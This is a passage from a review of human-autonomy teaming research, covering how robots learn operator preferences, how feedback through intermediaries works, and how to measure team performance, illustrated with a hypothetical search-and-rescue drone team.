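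Predictions also helped agents work with real people in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). An agent that expected its human partner to deliver a finished soup could start preparing onions for the next one. The agent that used these predictions to choose its actions had the highest average score in all five kitchens, though not every difference was significant.

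Inferring what a teammate wants from their actions is harder. A searcher who walks north may think the hikers are more likely to be there, or may expect the drone to search the south. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a robot can infer from an action depends on the person's whole strategy. When the robot is unsure, it can start with work that is useful either way. In the building game in *AssistanceZero* (2025), only the human can see the planned structure, but the assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about it.

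A team can also prepare through cross-training, in which the human and the robot practise each other's jobs. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains that the robot first learns the person's strategy by watching them do their own job. The two then swap roles, and the robot learns what the person wants from it by watching them do its job. In the studies the paper reports, cross-training made teamwork more fluent and increased people's trust in the robot. The drone team could practise this way in a simulator, with the searcher flying the drone and the software moving a simulated searcher.

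A robot can keep learning during the task as well. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a robot learned how its teammate balanced two goals, a single trade-off, and adjusted its own priorities to match. Trust and performance improved compared with two robots that didn't adapt. Someone new to a job may still be discovering what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) shows mathematically that the people who learn their own preferences best don't always make the best teams, because others may reveal more of what they learn through their choices.

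### Learning from which robot the operator helps

An operator who takes over a struggling robot gives comparative feedback without answering a question. Choosing to help one of four robots suggests that it needed help more than the other three. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) used such choices to help one person manage a larger fleet.

In this method, the operator first controls a single robot, and the software trains the robots to imitate the operator. The operator then watches four robots and takes over whichever one seems to need it most. From these choices, the software learns to score how useful it would be to take over a robot in a given situation, with the same formula used for picking the best of several plans. Finally, the operator manages 12 robots, and the software automatically switches control to the one with the highest score.

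Swamy and colleagues first tested this with a simulated operator whose true scores they knew. The software's choice of robot matched the true scores 79 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a simpler method that assumed any robot the operator hadn't chosen didn't need help. An operator may pass over a robot in trouble because another is in worse trouble, so comparing the robots with each other gives a more accurate picture.

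Twelve people then guided robots through rooms with hazards and health packs in a video game. With 12 robots, the teams performed significantly better when the software chose which one the person controlled than when the person chose. The software also learned different habits from different people. One person's model gave priority to helping robots near the goal and another's to helping those near health packs, which were the places where each person's robots tended to fail.

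People rated the task easier with the software's help, at 4.5 out of 7 compared with 2.9. They also felt more successful at first, but after they saw their scores the difference was no longer significant. Swamy and colleagues had hoped that the robots would learn more from help in difficult situations, but the robots' slight improvement when the software chose was not significant.

In a pilot version, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended and left the choice to the operator. People found this confusing and preferred the automatic switch. Automatic switching may suit a game, but a rescue coordinator who has just heard of a hiker's possible location needs a way to refuse the switch.

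The method also assumes that each robot's need for help is independent of the others. This is reasonable for robots in separate places, as in Swamy and colleagues' game, but not for drones that share a valley. A drone stuck in the north matters much less if the searcher is already there, so the software would have to score the state of the whole team.

### Passing feedback through an intermediary

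A searcher with cold hands and a bad radio signal may not be able to instruct the drone directly. A colleague at base, or a voice program, could pass on the searcher's feedback. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) compared these two kinds of intermediary in a packing task. The feedback consisted of corrections, which a learning system can treat as comparisons.

Twelve people played a resident whose belongings a robot arm was packing. The robot first placed an object without knowing the resident's preference. The resident then corrected the placement through either a human expert or a voice program. With the expert, the resident raised an open palm to stop the robot, then explained the correction while the expert steered the arm remotely. With the voice program, the resident gave one spoken instruction, such as "group it with Object 2", and the program used fixed rules to convert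 it into a position. The software stored both kinds of correction as a direction and distance from another object. After the researchers rearranged the other objects, the robot applied the stored correction to the new layout.

Each person did three tasks: protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing objects tightly or loosely, and keeping related objects together. Kotapati and colleagues scored each placement from 0 to 1 and counted the two intermediaries as equivalent if a statistical test showed that their average scores differed by less than 0.1.

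| Task | Correction: are the intermediaries equivalent? | Change after rearrangement, human expert | Change after rearrangement, voice program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Not shown | Not significant | Not significant |
| Compactness | Yes | Better | Better |
| Grouping | Yes | Not significant | Worse |

The improvement in compactness came from the new layout, since nobody had corrected the robot again. Kotapati and colleagues suggest that grouping got worse because a fixed direction and distance doesn't capture the idea of belonging together. That can't fully explain the decline, because the software stored the expert's corrections in the same form. The expert may have chosen positions that happened to work better after the rearrangement, or 12 people may be too few to reveal a decline.

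Eight of the 12 participants found the two intermediaries equally easy to use. Five considered the expert more reliable, three the voice program, and four saw no difference. The setup helped the voice program somewhat, because participants had a card listing the commands it accepted and the tasks fitted those commands. The expert, who had more than 200 hours of practice, could handle requests nobody had planned for.

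The grouping result matters for a drone team because an instruction can be right when someone gives it and wrong an hour later. Suppose a searcher asks for the drone to stay close, and the intermediary records this as "300 metres north of the trailhead". When the searcher moves on, the drone stays behind. The intermediary should instead record "within 300 metres of the searcher" and read it back before the drone acts on it, in line with Kotapati and colleagues' advice that voice programs confirm what they have understood. When asking a searcher to compare plans, the intermediary would also need to describe what both the drone and the searcher do in each one, since a searcher who hears only the drone's part will give the kind of answers that cancelled out in the valley.

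## Testing whether better communication improves team performance

To find out whether a feedback method helps, a rescue service has to compare whole searches with and without it. A voice program can pass on every preference correctly and still make a search worse if the searcher loses ten minutes of daylight talking to it.

### What to measure

The first thing to measure is the result of the mission, such as the share of the area searched or the time until the team finds the hikers. The service should decide how to combine these figures into a score before the trial, so that nobody can choose the formula that makes the new software look best. It should also ask experienced coordinators what the score leaves out, since operators in earlier experiments sometimes departed from the official score for their own reasons.

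A mission score doesn't show why a team did well. *When robots reshape teams* separates taskwork, which depends on each member's own abilities, from teamwork, which is how well the members coordinate. A clearer map might help the coordinator work faster without improving anything between the coordinator and the drones. Other measures help to tell the two apart:

| Measure | One way to take it | How it can mislead |
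|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the learned objective and the operator's wishes | Show new pairs of plans and count how often the software predicts the operator's choice | Easy pairs make any model look good |
| Situation awareness | Ask factual questions during the mission, or count the events the operator notices | Operators who rate their own awareness can't allow for what they missed |
| Workload | Ratings, busy time or reaction times | An operator who overlooks a problem has less to do |
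| Trust | Ratings, plus how often the operator accepts good advice and rejects bad advice | More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it |
| Coordination | Record who sends what to whom, and whether it arrives before anyone asks | A flood of messages can be a sign of confusion |

In O'Neill's review of 76 studies, 70 measured performance, 39 workload, 24 trust, 23 situation awareness and 15 coordination. How well a learned objective matches what the operator wants is not among the common measures. O'Neill criticizes researchers for almost always treating these quantities as fixed, although all of them can change during a mission. For example, an average trust rating for the whole afternoon would not show when the coordinator stopped trusting the drones.

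Coordination takes the most work to measure. Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019), in *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe four approaches: sorting messages into categories by hand, analysing the text by computer, mapping who talks to whom, and analysing voices. They also built a tool that logs each message's sender and recipient as the team works. The log can be turned into a map in which thicker lines show more messages.

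### Why satisfaction can't stand in for performance

Asking coordinators whether they like the new software would be much easier than measuring team performance. Their answers matter, because people may ignore a tool that annoys them, but the answers can be a poor guide to performance.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had people supervise four simulated drones that were looking for soldiers. The drones found and photographed possible targets, which someone then had to label as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each five-minute mission, participants chose the route with no enemies on it for a convoy. The 41 people in the analysis each worked at four levels of autonomy:

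- At the manual level, the person labelled every target without help.
- At the advice level, the drone suggested a label and the person entered one.
- At the consent level, the drone filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it.
- At the veto level, the drone labelled the target and filed it, and the person could change the label afterwards.

| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
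|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| People who chose a wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Workload score | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants rated advice significantly less effective than working manually, yet they labelled targets about as well with it. Nobody chose a wrong route with advice, compared with four wrong routes in manual work, though that difference could easily be chance. Their comments suggest they disliked advice because they still had to examine every picture, so it saved them no work. A designer who relied on the ratings would have dropped advice and left operators to work manually.

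The consent and veto levels led to significantly better labelling, less stress and less workload than the two lower levels. But at the veto level, people left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. The paper counts 26 targets per mission, of which the drones missed two and mislabelled two. If the score covers all 26, someone who did nothing at the veto level would have scored about 85 per cent, so human supervision added only about four percentage points. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels, so they would not have shown any of these effects.

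Ratings also did not match results in a cooking game. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, recruited 114 people online to make and deliver soup with a series of AI partners. Each person played 20 one-minute rounds. After every two rounds, they reported which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

Some of the partners had trained only with copies of themselves or with a group of other agents, and others with a model of human play. The new method, Fictitious Co-Play, trained an agent with 32 training partners, each saved at beginner, intermediate and expert stages. Teams with this agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to the main alternatives.

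The scores were less informative for the other partners. Teams delivered similar amounts with the agent trained on a model of human play and the one trained in a group (the difference was not significant), but people clearly preferred the first. One player noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck. Players have to put up with every collision, including those that don't reduce deliveries and so don't affect the team score.

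McDonald and Gonzalez's later cooking study and Siu and colleagues' later Hanabi study looked at people's preferences as well as team scores. Strouse and colleagues had suggested using such preferences to fine-tune agents before release, but in their own experiment they used them only to evaluate the partners.

People may also judge a partner by whether they think it is a human or an AI. *Two Many Cooks* (2021) describes a word-guessing study by Ashktorab and colleagues in which teams performed about equally well with human and AI partners, but people found the AI less intelligent and less likeable.

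### A test with three conditions

Suppose the rescue service wants to know whether searches go better when coordinators teach the planner by comparing plans. In a simulator, each team runs three searches of similar difficulty. The scores here are invented:

| Condition | Where the planner gets its weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | The service's usual defaults, which the coordinator can't change | 60 |
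| Real feedback channel | The coordinator's answers during the search | 72 |
| True priorities | The correct weights, from the start | 80 |

The first and third scores show how much there is to gain, and the second shows how much of it the team actually gets:

share of the possible gain = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 60%

Everything else should stay the same in all three conditions, including the coordinator's display, the calls they take and their ability to reject a dangerous plan. The order of the conditions should vary between teams. The defaults should be the ones the service uses, because almost any feedback would look good next to a deliberately bad setting.

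The third condition requires the researchers to know the true priorities. The simplest approach is to assign them, as Tung and colleagues did, and score the mission accordingly. For example, researchers could tell the coordinator that coverage counts four times as much as battery reserve. This probably makes the coordinator's job easier than in a real search, where coordinators don't start with a ratio in mind.

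If the real channel scored only 64, the team would be getting 20 per cent of the possible gain from having the right weights, but the score wouldn't show why the rest was lost. The coordinator may have answered carelessly, or the software may have asked uninformative questions, learned the right weights too late, or taken up time that the coordinator needed for witnesses.

The researchers can narrow this down with a replay, in which they give the planner the weights it had learned by the end and run the search again without questions. If the replay scores 76, the software had learned most of what it needed, and the team lost the other 12 points by learning late and answering questions. If it scores 64 again, the learned weights are probably the problem, and the researchers can compare them with the true ones.

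A low figure also doesn't show that the coordinator contributes little, because the test measures only what the coordinator adds by teaching the planner weights. A coordinator who spots a faulty plan helps the team in all three conditions. The third condition also isn't a strict upper limit. If priorities change halfway through, a team whose coordinator tells the planner could outperform a team whose planner has weights that were correct only at the start, and the figure would exceed 100 per cent. The figure will be negative if the questions hurt the team's performance more than they help it.

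The service should report the scores as well as the percentage, because 90 per cent of a one-point gain is a smaller improvement than 30 per cent of a 20-point gain. The percentage is also very sensitive to chance. If 25 different teams take part in each condition, and scores within a condition typically vary by 15 points, the 95 per cent range for the 12-point improvement would run from about 4 points to 20, or from a fifth of the possible gain to all of it. Having every team do all three conditions usually narrows the range, because it removes the effect of differences in skill between teams.

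The 2012 priority-setting experiment had the first two conditions but not the third. It found no significant difference in mission performance, but without the third condition, we can't tell whether operators failed to convey their priorities or better weights would have improved performance only slightly.

### What the 76 studies found

Much of the research on human-autonomy teams looks more broadly at what makes these teams perform well. In O'Neill's review, agents with more autonomy generally led to better results. However, 11 of the 15 studies that varied autonomy did so by having the agent take on more of the work, which makes this result less surprising. More reliable agents also consistently helped, while transparency had mixed effects.

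All-human teams usually outperformed mixed teams. Their members gave each other more status updates and had to repeat fewer requests. Training mixed teams to work together consistently helped. In one study, setting goals and clarifying roles before the task worked better than playing a cooperative team-building game.

The quality of communication had more consistent benefits than its quantity. Teams that sent more messages sometimes had a better shared understanding of the task but performed worse. One explanation is that people send more messages when they are in trouble, in which case sending fewer wouldn't help.

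To settle such questions, researchers need to test for mediation, which is when one thing affects another through a third. Suppose a new display raises both the mission score and the number of useful warnings the drones send. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the increase in score came through the warnings. O'Neill and colleagues found no study that formally reported a mediation analysis for communication. Their review therefore supports a link between good communication and good performance, but does not show how much of the performance is caused by the communication.

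All 76 studies used simulations, mostly of military or emergency work. O'Neill describes the participants as student teams assembled for the research, with little at stake. A student who crashes a simulated drone can start again, and may take risks that a rescue coordinator would not.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a May 2026 review of 104 studies, also concludes that the timing and structure of communication matter more than the amount. Its conclusions about autonomy are more cautious. It finds that autonomy is not always helpful or always harmful, and that much depends on how smoothly control passes between the person and the system and on whether the person keeps track of what is happening. It also describes a pursuit task in which subtle guidance improved performance and strengthened people's sense of autonomy, so an agent can sometimes coordinate with people without giving explicit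 instructions.

### The synthetic pilot

A long series of experiments examined communication more closely by putting a computer in one seat of a three-person crew. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe the task, in which a navigator, a pilot and a photographer fly a simulated drone over a list of targets for 40 minutes. Nobody has all the information, so they have to send text messages in a certain order:

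1. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target and its restrictions.
2. The pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed that suit the camera.
3. The photographer tells the others whether the picture is good.

The synthetic pilot was a detailed model of human thinking with a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and could handle misspelled messages. In 120 test runs with simple simulated crewmates, it scored 889, while human pilots averaged 767 in the experiment with real crews. But Cooke and colleagues predicted that the synthetic pilot would do better alone than as a teammate, because it would give and request information at the wrong times.

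The researchers compared crews that included the synthetic pilot with all-human crews that had either a novice or an expert pilot. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also compares three team configurations. Lyons and colleagues report that crews with the synthetic pilot scored about the same as crews with a novice and below those with an expert. The crews with the synthetic pilot also pushed less information, meaning that they volunteered less before anyone asked. Asking for information is called pulling. When a pilot pushes the new altitude, the photographer doesn't have to ask for it and wait for an answer.

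O'Neill adds that coordination was most rigid in the mixed crews and most changeable in the novice crews. The crews with an expert fell in between and performed best, keeping to a steady pattern or changing it as the situation required. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on this work, reports that mixed teams scored significantly lower on a measure of how well crews jointly notice and respond to unexpected events. It attributes this to synthetic agents' failure to anticipate what their teammates need.

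These findings are consistent with the evidence in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* that a stable order of messages is associated with better performance in this kind of task. A fixed order saves time on routine targets, but someone has to depart from it when the photographer's screen goes blank.

Another experiment in the same simulator made things go wrong on purpose. An experimenter played the synthetic pilot for 22 crews, who flew ten missions each. Sometimes a screen lost its data. Sometimes the "AI" itself failed, for example by flying on before the photographer had taken the picture. The researchers then sorted the crews by performance and counted the messages they pushed per minute:

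| Crews | Nothing wrong | Screen failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Medium-performing | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Low-performing | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

All the crews volunteered more information when something failed, but the best crews increased it most when the pilot was at fault. This correlation is partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and a crew could overcome a failure only by exchanging the right information. So the result doesn't show that telling a weak crew to volunteer more information would make it a strong one.

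People's assumptions about the machine may also cause poor communication. In *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) describe an experiment in which the third crew member was always a person, but the researchers told some crews that it was a synthetic agent. According to their preliminary observations, these crews tended to ignore the supposed agent and write to it tersely. Demir, McNeese and Cooke used the same kind of comparison in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* to study how crews' behaviour relates to their performance. A coordinator who assumes that a drone can't understand feedback won't give it much, even if the drone can.

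### NASA's two-way planner and its assistant

The synthetic-pilot experiments changed an entire crew member, or what people believed about that crew member. Two NASA experiments instead changed the tools that a person and a system use to communicate.

In the first study, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had four airline dispatchers and two pilots monitor up to 30 simulated airliners from the ground (*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*). When a flight got into difficulty, the participants used a planner that ranked airports where the aircraft could land. In one example, a passenger fell ill, and the planner gave most weight to medical care and arrival time. It recommended Cheyenne over Denver, which was closer to the aircraft but further from a trauma centre.

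With the teaming features on, operators could see these weights, change them and ask for a new ranking. They also got a table of the facts behind each recommendation and an electronic checklist that divided the work between them and the software. Without these features, they still got ranked recommendations and some reasons, but they had a paper checklist and couldn't change the weights.

All six participants preferred the station with the features. They were significantly more confident in the airports they chose with the features (7.8 out of 9) than without them (6.3). They rated the weights 8.3 out of 9 for usefulness in deciding where to divert a flight.

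Six people's ratings can't show that the flights were safer, and Brandt and colleagues reported the behavioural results separately. Operators also got all the features together. They could give the planner more information, it showed them more, and the checklist saved them some steps, so any of these could have raised their confidence. Testing the effect of changing the weights alone would require a version that kept the table and checklist but let operators see the weights without changing them.

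The second experiment concerned messages from the system. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten licensed drone pilots to manage four drones mapping a wildfire. In half of the trials, an assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, explained changes if the pilot typed "why", and recommended a play when the risk reached 50. In the other trials, pilots had the same plays but had to notice problems themselves.

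Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant differences in objective performance or in ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust. Yet the pilots' actions look very different:

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted when one drone's battery drained too fast, out of 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Pilots who acted when visibility dropped, out of 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Average time to act on the drop in visibility, in seconds | 34 | 67 |
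| Self-rated situation awareness, out of 46 | 27.3 | 27.4 |

Eight pilots dealt with the battery problem with the assistant but not without it, and no pilot did the reverse. A split this one-sided would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The response times understate the difference because the average without the assistant leaves out the five pilots who never acted. Pilots rated their situation awareness almost the same in both conditions, even though most missed the battery problem without the assistant, so a factual question about the battery would have been a better measure.

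This still isn't strong evidence that the assistant improves pilots' judgement. The assistant told pilots what to do, and nearly all of them did it. None of the scenarios that Dulchinos and colleagues describe included a wrong recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show whether pilots would have rejected one. Workload ratings were low throughout, which suggests the task was too easy for an assistant to reduce the pilots' workload much.

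### Which messages the experiments varied

For comparative feedback, the most relevant experiments vary what the operator can tell the system while leaving everything else alone. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied something else:

| What varied | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's messages to the system | Priority-setting experiment of 2012 | Better situation awareness, no significant difference in mission performance |
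| System's messages to the operator | Dulchinos and colleagues | More pilots acted on problems, ratings about the same |
| System's messages to the operator | Plan A and plan B experiments | More correct rejections in some, none in others |
| Messages in both directions | Brandt and colleagues | Unanimous preference and more confidence |
| Who does which part of the work | Rebensky and colleagues | Better labelling when the drones did more |
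| Who chooses the robot to help | Scaled Autonomy | Better performance when the software chose |
| How far the person had to adapt | Human flexibility study | Faster work with a fixed plan |
| The teammate | Synthetic pilot and Strouse and colleagues | Scores depended on the partner, and preferences didn't always follow them |
| Nothing (correlation only) | Messages pushed during failures | The best crews pushed most |

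Scaled Autonomy comes closest to showing that comparative feedback improves a team's results, because its software had learned from the operator's own choices of which robot to help. But the experiment compared this software only with a person choosing. It didn't test software that had received no feedback, so the improvement may have come partly from the person no longer having to choose.

A test of feedback could borrow designs from other experiments. In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, people planned and wrote a popular article about astronomy with either another person or the language model DeepSeek. The experiment varied the kind of misunderstanding, either missing information or ambiguous wording, and measured communication efficiency, performance and trust separately. A rescue service could vary the reasons given for choosing a plan in the same way, leaving out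 the hut in one search and mentioning it vaguely in another.

*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* used data from 1,160 online trials in which an AI advisor sent text advice to teams of three people, who could reply by choosing from a list. The servers started new sessions automatically, so many teams could play at once from different places. A modest gain would be much easier to detect if the three-condition test were run this way than with six dispatchers or ten pilots. However, online volunteers are a poor substitute for professional search coordinators.
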